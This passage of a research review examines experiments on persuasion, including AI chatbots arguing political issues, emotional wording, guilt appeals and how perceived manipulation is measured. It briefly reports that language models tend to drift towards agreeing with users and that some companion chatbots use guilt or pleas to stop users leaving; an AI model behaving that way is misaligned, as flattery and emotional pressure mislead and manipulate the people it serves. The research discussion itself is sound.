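Averaged across models, the information prompt had no advantage. Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that it makes Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT less so. The evidence for the drop in GPT's persuasiveness is stronger, since the drop was large and appeared with both GPT models. That drop also contrasts sharply with Hackenburg and colleagues' third experiment, where GPT-4.5 gained about five points on the 100-point scale from the same prompt. The gains for Claude and Grok in August were under one point and could easily be due to chance.

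The choice of issues may explain some of the disagreement. The information prompt calls for facts that the person is unlikely to know, and Americans have been arguing about a $15 minimum wage for years. The British study covered 707 positions, many of them obscure, so its models could probably offer more facts that were new to people. Models given the plain prompt also cited evidence, but mixed it with more appeals to fairness and other moral values.

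To find out what worked, Chen, Kalla and Le had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten strategies. Conversations with more named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Urging people to act, for example by calling their representative that week, was most strongly associated with persuasion, and rebutting people's views was associated with less persuasion.

Nobody randomly assigned these strategies, though, and a model may adapt to the person it is talking to. It might suggest a phone call to someone it has already persuaded, which would make calls to action look more persuasive than they are. It might also give more statistics to someone who keeps objecting, which would hide some of the benefit of evidence. None of the ten strategies involved arousing fear, guilt or pity, so even if the ratings are right, they weaken the case for facts without strengthening the case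 for emotion.

### Where emotional wording made a difference

Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, found that emotion can affect how well people reason even when it barely affects how persuaded they are. They took short fallacious arguments, such as that ferrets must make wonderful pets because more and more people keep them, and used language models to add emotion while keeping the faulty reasoning. To the ferret argument, a model added an invitation to imagine the joy of watching the animals dart around the room.

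People who read the emotional versions were 5.5% less accurate at judging whether an argument was fallacious, so someone who would have judged 60 of 100 arguments correctly would get about 57 right. Their score for naming the type of fallacy, which combines how many they found with how often they were right, was 14.5% lower. Yet they rated the emotional versions as only slightly more convincing.

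If this holds more widely, emotional wording may protect a bad argument from criticism more than it makes the argument attractive. Similarly, Green and Brock found that readers absorbed in a story circled fewer passages that seemed false. This protection helps persuaders because people found arguments more convincing when they noticed no fallacy in them, though it helps honest persuaders less because their arguments don't need it.

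Readers' reported feelings mattered more than the wording. People who perceived fear, sadness or enjoyment in an argument found it more convincing than people who perceived no emotion. This is a correlation, and someone who already accepts an argument about a danger is more easily frightened by it. Chen, Greschner and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o added emotion to arguments or removed it. In more than half of the cases, this did not change how convincing the argument was. When it did, emotion more often made the argument more convincing than less convincing. Such a mixture would produce a small positive average effect.

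In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), Jiang, Guo and colleagues had 266 people either read a model's statement on a controversial topic or debate the topic with a model. Human opinions barely moved, while the model drifted towards the human's view. Changes of position, mostly the model's, were most likely in exchanges where the participant told a personal story. Language models have a known tendency to agree with their users, so this is weak evidence that stories persuade people. At most, it hints that people are more open to changing their minds while talking about their own lives.

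### What the storytelling prompt can't show

Hackenburg and colleagues compared instructions to a model, and it is uncertain what those instructions made people feel, so their ranking doesn't show that feeling adds nothing to persuasion. Before their main study, Chen, Greschner and colleagues checked which emotions people saw in their own material. The models made arguments more emotional in 94% of cases, but in 74% the emotion that human judges saw wasn't the one the researchers had asked for. A model told to evoke sadness might produce something closer to anger, or just flowery prose.

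Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether they had enjoyed the conversation, learned from it, heard strong arguments and felt understood, but not whether they had felt moved, afraid or ashamed. So the storytelling result could mean that emotion doesn't persuade, or that the stories aroused little emotion. No prompt told the models to use fear or guilt, which some companion chatbots use when users try to leave.

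The comparison also didn't fully separate stories from facts. The storytelling prompt instructed models to include facts in their stories, and those conversations contained more claims than the ones with the basic prompt. The information prompt instructed models to "focus on building a logical case rather than using emotional appeals", but a statistic about child deaths can be upsetting even when a model presents it drily.

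Models have no experiences to recount, so the prompt had the model describe someone it had supposedly spoken to online. Participants knew from the consent form that they might be talking to an AI, and some may have found such an anecdote phoney. In Kubin and colleagues' research, people respected an opponent who had lived through something relevant. A model that invents an acquaintance can't earn that respect honestly, so we can't infer much from its weak results about how persuasive a mother could be when describing her own son's nine days in hospital.

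Information, by contrast, may persuade partly by making the speaker seem expert. The information prompt included instructions to cite studies and speak authoritatively. A participant who hears 22 claims in nine minutes can't weigh them all, and may conclude that the model is knowledgeable. Marusich and colleagues found a similar effect in an experiment where 320 people made judgements such as whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o offered a prediction, with or without a written explanation. People followed the prediction more often when it came with an explanation, whether it was right or wrong, and their judgements became no more accurate. To separate the effect of evidence from that of apparent expertise, researchers could compare relevant claims with an equal number of irrelevant ones delivered in the same confident tone.

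The ranking could also change with time. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the prompts using opinions measured straight after the conversation, but in Graeber and colleagues' research stories had overtaken statistics by the next day. In Hackenburg and colleagues' own follow-up, talking with GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.8 points at first, and reading a short message it had written moved them by 6.1. After a month the figures were 3.2 and 3.0, so the advantage of conversation had almost disappeared. They don't report a similar follow-up for each prompt, so the 2.29-point lead for information might last, vanish or reverse.

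Finally, all these participants had agreed to take part in a paid survey, which guarantees a persuader some attention, and this may matter a great deal. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a single survey conversation in which an AI openly discussed universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. But when a chatbot worked arguments about it into people's conversations over eight weeks, their views hardly changed, although the researchers tried hard to get the arguments across.

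Defenders of emotional appeals say that feeling draws attention and makes a subject seem to matter. Survey participants already have some reason to focus on the subject because they are paid to consider it, while people who receive a letter about measles may be busy with other things. Emotion might therefore add more to a real letter than it did to these conversations, but testing this would require an experiment in which people are free to stop reading.

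## Whether a stronger appeal backfires: the evidence on guilt

The experiments with language models left out guilt, but researchers have tested it in messages written by people. The three views of emotional appeals predict different results when such a message becomes harsher. If emotion persuades, a harsh reproach should work better than a gentle one. If audiences notice tactics and resist them, persuasion should rise as the reproach gets harsher, then fall. If facts account for most of the persuasion, the harshness of the reproach should hardly matter.

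A guilt appeal that is stronger than the most effective one may still persuade better than no appeal, so a fall after the peak isn't necessarily a backfire. Researchers need to test at least three strengths of the same appeal to find a peak, and they need a group that saw no appeal to find a backfire. Most of the research on guilt meets only one of these requirements.

### Why guilt is the sharpest test

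A guilt appeal criticises the reader's own conduct, whereas a frightening letter about measles warns of an outside threat. People feel guilty when they judge that they have broken their own standards, or are about to. Readers who accept that judgement want to put things right, and a persuader can suggest how, but those who reject it see an unfair accusation and may get angry with the persuader. Anger is one of the two components of reactance, so guilt seems more likely than most emotions to turn people against the message.

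*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effect of Guilt on Compliance* (Boster, Cruz and colleagues, 2016) pooled 47 results and found that inducing guilt made people more willing to comply with requests (a correlation of .26). But in that line of research, people typically do something wrong, or think they have, before anyone asks them for a favour. A guilt appeal has to make readers feel guilty with a message, when they may not think they have done anything wrong.

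Huhmann and Brotherton (1997), in *A content analysis of guilt appeals in popular magazine advertisements*, found guilt appeals in 5.8% of 2,769 advertisements, slightly more than the 4.8% that used fear. They describe three kinds of guilt. Reactive guilt is about something a person has done, anticipatory guilt is about something they might do, and existential guilt comes from being better off than others.

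A writer can add or remove blame without changing how much suffering an appeal describes. "Last night, two million children in the U.S. went to bed hungry" states a fact, while "Last night, you let a child go to bed hungry again" blames the reader, even though it mentions only one child.

### Working mothers and dental floss

Much of the case for a peak goes back to *Guilt Appeals in Advertising* (Coulter and Pinto, 1995), which studied how 60 working mothers responded to advertisements with low, moderate or high levels of guilt. The mothers felt most guilty after seeing the moderate advertisements. Their emotions, particularly anger, helped explain why the level of guilt in the advertisements affected their attitudes and what they believed about the company.

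Long (2024), in *Do Efficacy Cues Moderate the Persuasive Effects of Guilt and Shame Appeals?*, describes this study of dental floss advertisements and two earlier ones, on microwave dinners and bread, as all showing that moderate guilt persuades best. However, Coulter and Pinto report a peak only in how guilty the mothers felt. Attitudes became less favourable as the level of guilt rose, which suggests that the mildest advertisements did best.

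The study was also small. If each mother saw only one level, there were about 20 in each group. Groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.9 standard deviations or larger, and the effects of different versions of a message rarely differ by that much. A significant effect found in such a small study is probably an overestimate.

### Suspicion of the company

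A strong guilt appeal might also fail because people suspect the motives behind it. Cotte, Coulter and Moore (2005), in *Enhancing or disrupting guilt*, studied the roles of credibility and perceived manipulation in guilt advertising. Singh, Crisafulli and Quamina (2019), in *How Intensity of Cause-Related Marketing Guilt Appeals Influences Consumers*, report that this study linked suspicion of a company's motives to more negative attitudes towards the company.

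A link like this can run in both directions, because people readily suspect a company they already dislike. The wording of the questions can also strengthen the link. In one item that Long adapted from Cotte and colleagues, respondents say whether the advertisement's creator "tried to manipulate me in ways I did not like", so anyone who agrees is also reporting that they disliked something about the advertisement.

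Singh and colleagues compared two strengths of guilt in advertisements that linked a brand to a good cause. They stopped people in shopping areas in south-east England and showed each a one-minute clip featuring H&M, Samsung or Subway. The strong clips used strong language, melancholic music and images such as severely malnourished children. The mild clips used gentler language and music, and images such as brighter days for children with cancer. The final sample was 181 people.

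| Average rating, mild clip / strong clip | H&M | Samsung | Subway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt felt | 2.04 / 3.99 | 2.19 / 3.74 | 2.26 / 5.20 |
| Belief that the company's motives are good | 5.25 / 2.52 | 5.00 / 3.50 | 5.92 / 2.40 |
| Image of the company | 5.73 / 2.05 | 5.17 / 2.93 | 5.72 / 2.78 |
| Intention to buy | 5.22 / 2.37 | 5.58 / 2.63 | 5.88 / 2.91 |

Here the stronger clips made people feel guiltier, unlike the strongest advertisements in Coulter and Pinto's study. People who saw the stronger clips also trusted the companies less and were much less inclined to buy.

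These differences are too large to take at face value. The gap in H&M's image is more than six standard deviations. Some figures are also hard to reconcile. Average identification with H&M was 3.60 after the strong clip and 5.01 after the mild one, a gap of about two standard deviations, yet the statistical test of that gap showed practically no difference.

Even if the figures are right, the experiment compared only two strengths of appeal, so it can't show whether the effect rises and then falls as the appeal gets stronger. Nor can it show whether either appeal backfired, because there was no neutral clip for comparison. It also measured opinions of the companies, not whether people cared more or less about sick and hungry children.

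### When the sponsor has nothing to sell

The three early studies that Long cites in favour of a peak all advertised products to working mothers. Two later experiments tested appeals with a public purpose and had different results. One, from 2005, used appeals to join a bone marrow registry and found no peak. In the other, Turner and Underhill's 2012 test of messages about preparing for emergencies, the strongest guilt appeal aroused the most guilt and led to more favourable attitudes. It also made people angriest with the source, so such anger doesn't always prevent persuasion.

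Monique Turner and colleagues then varied the sponsor's motive in a single experiment. George Washington University's *What's the Effect of Guilt Appeal?* reports that strong guilt appeals made people angry whether the sponsor was selling something or promoting a public good. But when the purpose was public, people rated the stronger appeals more persuasive. People may be more willing to accept a reproach from someone who doesn't profit from it. These ratings don't show whether anyone changed their mind.

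An older review, *Guilt and Social Influence* (O'Keefe, 2000), is less encouraging. Across five studies, more explicit guilt appeals were less persuasive than less explicit ones (r = −.26, or a d of about −0.54). If one reader of each version were picked at random, the reader of the less explicit version would be more persuaded about 65 times in 100. That is a substantial difference, but five studies are few. Explicitness is also not the same as strength, since a photograph of a starving child may be harder to bear than an open accusation.

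### Guilt compared with no guilt

*When guilt works* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2023) pooled 26 studies with 7,512 people. It included only experiments that compared guilt with an emotionally neutral control, so its results bear on whether guilt backfires. On average guilt didn't backfire, with an overall effect of g = 0.19 (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.28). If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who received the guilt appeal would have the higher score about 55 times in 100.

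That average includes outcomes that aren't persuasion, such as how guilty people felt (0.46). The effects were 0.14 for attitudes, 0.29 for intentions and 0.16 for behaviour. Weighted by the number of results behind each, these three average 0.20, so the overall figure is a fair guide to persuasion. Behaviour had the fewest results of the three, with 14.

The effect also varied with what the appeal contained.

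| Content of the guilt appeal | Average effect without it (studies) | Average effect with it (studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Blames the audience for the harm | 0.36 (14) | 0.08 (12) |
| Presents the cause as within the audience's control | 0.22 (8) | 0.18 (18) |
| Suggests a way to make amends | −0.20 (3) | 0.22 (23) |

Appeals that only described suffering did much better than appeals that blamed the audience. This is hard to explain with theories in which guilt depends on feeling responsible. Peng and colleagues suggest that people can feel guilty about suffering they didn't cause, and that accusing them prompts them to justify themselves.

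The negative figure for appeals that offered no way to make amends is the closest this meta-analysis comes to finding a backfire, but it comes from only three studies. People who can't relieve their guilt by acting may relieve it by rejecting the message, as frightened people do in the extended parallel process model. Suggesting amends also carries a risk. Peng and colleagues cite experiments in which people who felt guilty responded well to subtle cues about how to put things right, but a direct request could make them feel coerced.

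These comparisons are between studies, so other differences between the studies may explain the results. When Peng and colleagues analysed the features together, the estimated disadvantage of blame was 0.28, but its interval ran from a disadvantage of 0.60 to an advantage of 0.04. The interval for suggesting amends also included zero. Peng and colleagues report that control still made a significant difference, although its interval runs from −2.54 to 2.24, which includes no effect and large effects in either direction.

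Blame probably weakens a guilt appeal and may leave it with almost no effect. Press coverage has been too confident about this. In Washington State University's *Guilt not as persuasive if directly tied to personal responsibility*, one of the researchers says that making people feel responsible "is not actually effective".

Peng and colleagues also checked for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish mainly successful studies. They concluded that there was none, because two statistical tests found no link between the precision of a result and its size, and a third method found no missing studies. However, they report using the third method to look for missing results on the right of the plot, where unusually large effects would be. Unpublished failures would mostly leave a gap on the left. The 22 published studies also had an average effect of 0.22, compared with 0.01 for the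 four unpublished ones. Four studies are too few to settle the matter, but the true effect may well be smaller than 0.19.

Nearly all the studies measured the effect immediately. The only one that waited more than a week found an effect of −0.03.

### Does persuasion peak?

Peng and colleagues' meta-analysis can't test for a peak because it excluded studies that only compared different levels of guilt. Turner and Rains (2021), in *Guilt Appeals in Persuasive Communication*, tested for one directly by pooling 26 comparisons of more and less intense appeals. The more intense versions made people feel guiltier (r = .29) but also angrier (r = .24, from eight comparisons). The average effect on attitudes and intentions was almost nil (r = .02, according to Long).

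Turner and Rains then asked whether the comparisons that aroused more guilt also produced more persuasion. They found neither a steady rise in persuasion, as would be expected if more guilt always helped, nor a rise followed by a fall, as would be expected if persuasion peaked at some level of guilt.

This test could treat an increase from no guilt to a little the same as an increase from a lot to even more, though only the second might take people past a peak. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using how guilty people felt as a share of the scale's maximum, and again found no pattern. But 26 comparisons on different subjects could easily miss a moderate curve, especially if the peak comes at a lower level of guilt for dental floss than for bone marrow.

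The two meta-analyses are fairly consistent. Some guilt persuades slightly better than none, but extra guilt adds almost nothing on average. Persuasion seems to level off rather than fall as guilt increases. Tannenbaum and colleagues found a similar pattern for fear, with little difference between moderate and high levels. The increase in anger may cancel out any persuasive effect of the extra guilt, but this is difficult to check because only eight comparisons measured anger.

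Individual experiments add little to the case for a peak. Long reviews six. The three counted in favour of a peak were all commercial, and Coulter and Pinto found it in felt guilt, not in attitudes. Two others found no peak, and in the sixth the result depended on the sponsor.

A convincing test would have to be much larger. Detecting a typical difference between two messages (d = 0.20) with 80% probability takes about 390 people per group, or nearly 1,200 to compare three strengths of guilt. The studies Peng and colleagues pooled averaged 289 participants.

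### Strength or blame

Even a large experiment could be misleading if its stronger appeals also contained more blame. Writers usually make a guilt appeal stronger by describing worse harm, accusing the reader more directly, or both. If they do both and persuasion falls, either change could be the cause.

An accusation can also shift from guilt, which concerns what people did, to shame, which judges the whole person. In 2013 Boudewyns, Turner and Paquin tested this difference with two posters about sexually transmitted infections, described in Scientific American's *Guilt-Tripping for the Public Good Often Achieves Its Intended Result*. The question on the guilt poster was what would give a partner an infection, and the answers included "someone with forgetful behavior". The question on the shame poster was who would, and the answers included "a selfish person". Both posters made people feel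 guilty, but people who saw the shame poster felt angrier and more manipulated.

Some of the harm that researchers attribute to strong guilt may therefore come from shame. Long tried to replicate the result, but bots and careless respondents reduced a planned sample of 500 to 92. The shame poster also didn't produce reliably more shame than the guilt poster, so the attempt is weak evidence for or against the result.

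A better experiment would vary harm and blame separately. For measles, it might use six letters that differ only in one sentence:

| Harm described | No blame | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | "A newborn can catch measles from an older child." | "You could be the reason a newborn catches measles." |
| Moderate | "A newborn who catches measles from an older child can end up in hospital." | "You could be the reason a newborn ends up in hospital with measles." |
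| Severe | "A newborn who catches measles from an older child can die." | "You could be the reason a newborn dies of measles." |

If persuasion fell from mild to severe in both columns, the strength of the appeal would be the problem. If it fell only in the second column, describing severe harm would be safe as long as the letter blamed nobody. A seventh group that received no letter would show whether any of the six letters backfired. None of the experiments above used this design.

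### The guilt letter

The health authority's guilt letter tells parents that they must book today and that they "will have let it happen" if their child infects a newborn. This blames them in advance, and appeals that blamed people had an average effect of only 0.08 in the research that Peng and colleagues pooled. In its favour, the letter lets parents avoid the guilt by booking an appointment, and the authority has nothing to sell. It also criticises what parents do, although many would probably take it as a judgement on what kind of parent they are.

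Evidence from other health messages is contradictory. Peng and colleagues found an average effect of −0.01, from only two studies. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Guilt on Health-Related Attitudes and Intentions*, Xu and Guo pooled eight studies with 2,061 people and found r = .49, or a d of about 1.1, nearly four times the average effect of fear appeals. Peng and colleagues object that several of those studies varied things that weren't meant to arouse guilt, such as beliefs about what other people do.

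In 2016 the drug company Merck ran a television advertisement for its vaccine against human papillomavirus. A woman with cervical cancer appeared as her childhood self and asked her parents whether they had known about the vaccine. According to Scientific American, the campaign caused intense protest, though Turner admired it as persuasion. The public anger doesn't show whether more parents had their children vaccinated. Because Merck sells the vaccine, people also had more reason to be suspicious than they might with a health authority.

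The authority could still mention newborns without accusing parents: "Newborns are too young for the measles vaccine, so they rely on the rest of us to keep measles away. You can book your child's appointment online." The persuasion researcher Robin Nabi recommends "we" over "you" because sharing responsibility avoids casting anyone as the culprit. The new version also replaces the command with an easy way to act. It might arouse less guilt, but based on the evidence from Peng and colleagues, it would probably persuade more parents.

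The original letter would probably do slightly better than no letter, or make no difference. It could backfire, particularly among parents who already distrust the authority, but the average results give no strong reason to expect that. It is more likely to make parents angry, since stronger guilt appeals tend to provoke anger even when they persuade.

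## Whether seeming manipulative harms the claim or only the speaker

A parent can resent a letter that uses guilt to urge vaccination and still book the appointment. Some users of companion chatbots similarly stay after receiving a plea not to leave, but resent it. If most people react this way, a health authority that seems manipulative loses goodwill but still gets children vaccinated. If the resentment spreads to the claim, parents also think less of the vaccine.

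Research on advertising is a poor guide to whether seeming manipulative harms the claim or only the speaker. A company that praises its own dental floss is often the only source for what it says, so people who distrust the company have good reason to doubt its claims. Measles is dangerous no matter who says so, but a parent can't check for themselves that two vaccine doses prevent 97 of every 100 cases, so distrust of the health authority might still weaken their belief in that figure.

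The psychologist Gerben van Kleef has proposed that people respond to someone else's emotion in two ways. They may draw a conclusion about the subject ("If she's this frightened, it must be serious") or react to the person ("What an unpleasant man"). In his theory, people are more likely to draw conclusions about the subject when the display of emotion seems acceptable, and to turn against the person when it doesn't.

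### Tearful strangers and climate change

In *Emotions on Our Screens*, Andrews, Olson and Krupnikov (2026) studied how people judge strangers who express fear or sadness about climate change. They ran six preregistered experiments with nearly 6,400 Americans.

In the first, 865 people read a news article about adults who decide not to have children because of climate change. It quoted a teacher named Patrick or Patricia Merrill. In some versions the teacher talked calmly about an uncertain future, and in others the teacher also described being overwhelmed by sadness or fear. Readers judged the emotional response less appropriate than the calm one, whether the teacher was a man or a woman, and were less willing to discuss climate change with the emotional teacher. On average, though, they still considered the emotional response more appropriate than inappropriate.

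Readers who doubt climate change might have caused that result, so the second experiment varied which side the speaker was on. Its 1,200 participants read a television transcript in which a mother supported or opposed a plan to teach climate change in schools. In half the versions, the presenter added that thinking about the issue made the mother cry. The table shows how appropriate people found her response, on a scale from 0 to 1.

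| Reader's view of climate change | Calm mother | Tearful mother | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the mother's position | 0.67 | 0.58 | −0.095 |
| Conflicts with it | 0.38 | 0.32 | −0.060 |

Even people on her own side judged her less favorably for crying. But her tears made no detectable difference to how worried readers were about climate change or how willing they were to act on it, for example by signing a petition or attending a rally. The first experiment also found harm to the speaker but no effect on readers' views of climate change.

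This is weaker evidence than it may seem that the claim was unharmed. The mother was arguing about what schools should teach, so a reader could reject her argument without becoming less worried about the climate. With roughly 280 people per version, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was about 0.24 standard deviations or larger, which is more than the typical difference between two versions of a message. It also did not include a group that received no message.

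The third experiment asked 1,000 people about the journalist instead. Including a sad or frightened quotation didn't reliably change how credible they found the journalist or how appropriate they found the article. Readers seem to disapprove of the person who expresses the emotion, but not of whoever reports it.

In the fourth experiment, Andrews and colleagues presented the same sad statement as a private text message, a comment on a news site, a post on X or a quotation in the news. They had expected people to doubt the more public versions, but found few differences. People trusted the writer slightly less on X than in a text message (by 0.035), and even that result was borderline. Because every version was sad, the experiment doesn't show how sadness affects trust.

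### Sad faces

In the last two experiments, participants saw a screenshot of a TikTok post in which a woman's face appeared over a report on climate change. Her expression was either neutral or sad. With both expressions, her words were sad in the fifth experiment and neutral in the sixth.

| Effect of a sad face compared with a neutral one (scale from 0 to 1) | With sad words | With neutral words |
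|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | −0.075 | −0.07 |
| Sincere | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| Trustworthy | −0.061 | −0.05 |
| Trying to persuade | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

A drop of 0.07 equals about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. That is modest, but it appeared in two samples of more than 1,000 people each. Familiarity with TikTok didn't make people more forgiving. TikTok users trusted the woman more than non-users did when her face was neutral, but not reliably more when it was sad.

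As the last row of the table shows, people didn't think the sad woman was trying harder to persuade anyone, though they found her less sincere. In the sixth experiment, showing her face made her seem more intent on persuading, whatever her expression. The researchers never asked participants to rate how manipulative she was, although one wrote that she seemed "very insincere and manipulative". Others accused her of wanting attention, which someone can want without caring what anybody thinks about the climate. So these results mainly concern seeming fake, which overlaps with seeming manipulative but isn't the same.

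Neither of these experiments measured views on climate change afterwards, so nobody knows whether the loss of trust affected them. In the sixth experiment, 19% of commenters who saw no face asked for more information about the report or complained that it was missing, compared with 13% of those who saw the neutral face and 8% of those who saw the sad one. This may be because a sad face makes people think about the speaker instead of the evidence. But the researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and people who want more information don't necessarily comment to ask for it.

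Andrews and colleagues leave open whether emotional posts persuade more people overall. These posts attract more attention, so they could do so even if each reader finds them less convincing.

### Furious experts

Anger is a harder test, because many societies have strict rules about when people may show it. *Fret not thyself* (Van't Riet, Schaap and Kleemans, 2017) reported four experiments with 406 Dutch students, who read invented news articles in which someone criticised a decision or a policy. The first article had an angry and a calm version, both with the same arguments. In the angry version, a media expert was "furious" about plans to cancel a television quiz show and called them an outrage. In the calm version, the expert disagreed with the plans and called them unwise.

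The table gives average ratings on seven-point scales.

| Subject of the article | Appropriateness, calm / angry | Agreement with the speaker, calm / angry |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz show, first experiment | 5.82 / 4.32 | 5.25 / 4.99 |
| Quiz show, second experiment | 5.39 / 4.98 | 5.11 / 4.82 |
| University teaching | 4.93 / 4.36 | 4.84 / 4.65 |
| Transatlantic trade agreement | 5.16 / 4.52 | 3.49 / 3.71 |

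The angry speaker always seemed less appropriate. In the quiz show experiments, the furious expert also seemed less likeable and less competent. In the first experiment, the competence rating fell from 4.50 to 3.48. An expert who was merely "annoyed" seemed hardly any less likeable in either experiment, and was not rated reliably less competent.

Agreement fell slightly in three experiments and rose slightly in the fourth, but none of the changes was statistically significant. Weighting the four by sample size gives an average effect of about −0.10 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from roughly −0.32 to 0.13. Because the experiments were small, anger may have had no effect on agreement, or it may have reduced agreement by about as much as an average fear appeal increases it.

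They also tested anger that the speaker expressed but the audience mostly didn't come to feel. In the experiment on university teaching, students who read the angry speaker's words were no angrier about the policy than the other students (2.80 against 2.79). An angry speaker who also made the audience angry might have had a different effect.

Van't Riet and colleagues nevertheless concluded that anger had a negative effect on persuasion because it seemed inappropriate, and advised politicians to be careful with it. They based that conclusion on a statistical method called mediation analysis.

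### Why a correlation proves little

Researchers use mediation analysis to try to work out how a cause produces its effect. They multiply the strengths of two links, as in the earlier estimate of the harm a command does by making people angry. Here, the first link is from angry wording to how appropriate people find it, and the second is from appropriateness to agreement among people who saw the same wording. Researchers call the product the "indirect effect".

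In the trade experiment, anger lowered appropriateness by 0.64 points, and each point of appropriateness went with roughly a third of a point more agreement. Van't Riet and colleagues estimated that this reduced agreement by 0.24 points. But readers of the angry version agreed with the speaker 0.22 points more than the others did. If both figures are right, anger must have raised agreement by about 0.46 points in some other way. The researchers tested whether the angry speaker had won agreement by seeming dominant, but that accounted for only about 0.06 points, which could easily be chance.

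The loss may not have been real, which is a simpler explanation than a large hidden benefit. As with the anger that commands provoke, the researchers measured appropriateness but didn't vary it experimentally. A student who already supported the trade agreement had reason both to dislike the speaker's tone and to reject his argument. Van't Riet and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their evidence is only correlational.

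The same problem arises when people call a message manipulative. For an emotional letter about measles, the two explanations look like this:

- **The charge does the damage:** emotional letter → "this is manipulative" → less support for the vaccine
- **Earlier doubts do the damage:** emotional letter → "this is manipulative" ← earlier doubts about the vaccine → less support for the vaccine

In the second diagram, nothing leads from the charge of manipulation to support for the vaccine. The two are correlated because earlier doubts affect both.

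An invented example shows how far this can mislead. Suppose a health authority sends a calm letter to 100 parents and an emotional one to another 100. In each group, half the parents trust vaccines and rate their support at 6 out of 7, while the other half have doubts and rate it at 3. Neither letter changes anyone's mind. But 5 trusting parents and 15 doubtful ones call the calm letter manipulative, while 15 trusting parents and 35 doubtful ones say this of the emotional letter.

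| Invented letter | Parents who call it manipulative | Their average support | Average support among the others | Average for all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 20 | 3.75 | 4.69 | 4.50 |
| Emotional | 50 | 3.90 | 5.10 | 4.50 |

Within each group, parents who call the letter manipulative support the vaccine less. Taking the two groups together, a standard mediation analysis puts the gap at 1.10 points. The emotional letter also raises the share who make the charge by 30 percentage points, so the indirect effect is

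0.30 × (−1.10) = −0.33.

The emotional letter neither lost a third of a point by seeming manipulative nor regained it in some unknown way, though the analysis would suggest that it did both.

Researchers could avoid this mistake by measuring parents' views before the letter arrives and adjusting for them. But they can't adjust for everything that might matter, such as a quarrel with a doctor the week before. A reader who is unconvinced may also decide afterwards that the letter was manipulative, because "they were trying to manipulate me" is a more flattering explanation than "I didn't follow the argument". If researchers measure agreement and perceived manipulation only after the letter, they can't tell which came first.

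### Political sympathies and the charge of manipulation

There is good evidence that people judge methods of influence partly by whether they like the goal. Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017), in *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, studied nudges, which steer people's choices by changing how the options are presented, for instance by making one the default. (David Tannenbaum did not work on the meta-analysis of fear appeals.) Some critics object that nudges manipulate people into choices they aren't aware of making, according to Chicago Booth's *Your Politics Are Showing*.

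Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers found that people considered nudges in general more ethical when the example served a policy they favoured than when it served one they opposed. Both ordinary American adults and practising policymakers showed this bias. It disappeared when the researchers removed the political cues from the examples, which suggests that people had no settled political objection to the method itself.

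These studies were about policy tools, but extending their findings to emotional appeals seems reasonable. If one campaigner shows a photograph of a sick child to promote vaccination and another shows one to oppose it, each can probably expect the other's supporters to complain about manipulation.

The climate experiments allow a rough comparison between the effects of agreement and tears. In the school experiment, the mother's rating for appropriateness was 0.28 higher when she was on the reader's side, and this effect was about three times as large as the drop from tears. But sympathy can't explain the whole effect of the tears, because people who agreed with the mother also rated her lower for crying.

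Sympathy may affect some parts of the judgement more than others. In the experiment about the journalist, people who believed in climate change rated the journalist 0.30 higher for credibility than people who denied it. Yet the two groups gave almost the same answer when asked whether the journalist was trying to persuade them. They seem to have agreed about what the journalist was doing and disagreed about whether to trust it. Perceived manipulation includes a judgement about fairness, which leaves plenty of room for this kind of bias. (Only 169 participants were deniers, so a modest difference in perceived persuasion could have gone unnoticed.)

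Complaints are therefore a poor measure of the harm an emotional campaign does. Many may come from people whom no version of the letter would have persuaded. They could still matter to a health authority, since critics can pressure it or persuade others to distrust it, but they don't show that the letter weakened anyone's support for the vaccine.

### Messages whose claims survived

Larger studies have measured acceptance of the claim directly, without relying on mediation analysis. *The role of emotion in climate change communication* describes a preregistered experiment in which 3,463 people listened to a control message or to one of six messages about climate change and extreme weather. The six varied in how emotional the words were and whether the speaker delivered them with emotion. All six increased belief that climate change affects extreme weather, worry about it and support for government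 action, and they did so about equally.

About 500 people heard each message, so a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two of them would probably have shown up. Emotion therefore doesn't seem to have harmed the claim much, if at all. It didn't help the claim either, although people were more willing to share the neutrally worded message when the speaker delivered it emotionally. This somewhat supports the idea that emotional messages could reach more people without convincing each of them more.

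In *Be Worried, be VERY Worried*, Bloodhart, Swim and Dicicco (2019) measured an outcome closer to behaviour, whether people would sign a petition supporting a climate proposal by the US Environmental Protection Agency. Participants first read a message that expressed fear, sadness, anger or no emotion. Emotion neither increased nor reduced signing. In their other studies, people generally preferred messages without emotion, so stated preferences may be a poor guide to a message's effect.

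Bloodhart and colleagues also found that some emotional messages made the speaker seem more rational, strong or caring. This seems to contradict Andrews and colleagues, but Bloodhart's participants were considering messages they might send themselves, and people may judge feelings more kindly when they share them. The researchers also excluded anyone who didn't believe in climate change or opposed the message. In the first study, 35% of Republicans chose to send no message, compared with 3% of Democrats. The studies therefore can't show how emotion affects opponents, who may be the quickest to call it manipulative.

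The evidence suggests that showing emotion often harms the speaker a little and usually does no detectable harm to the claim. But most of this evidence concerns climate change, on which many Americans already have firm opinions. A stranger's show of emotion may matter more when people know little about a subject and have to rely on the speaker.

### What a warning can add

Researchers can better isolate the effect of suspicion by warning a randomly chosen half of the audience about a tactic before the message. Earlier doubts should be about equally common in both halves, so any later difference in attitude beyond chance must come from the warning. In Appel's study, a warning about manipulative commercials reduced liking for the advertisement but had no reliable effect on attitudes to the brand.

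Coleman, Thorson and Chen (2025) apply this reasoning to climate news in *But Is That Mediator Really the Cause?* They object that most mediation studies provide only correlational evidence, and they randomly varied both how a story framed climate change and whether readers' persuasion knowledge was active. They designed the frames to avoid provoking climate sceptics, so the experiment did not test displays of fear or grief, but the same design could test them.

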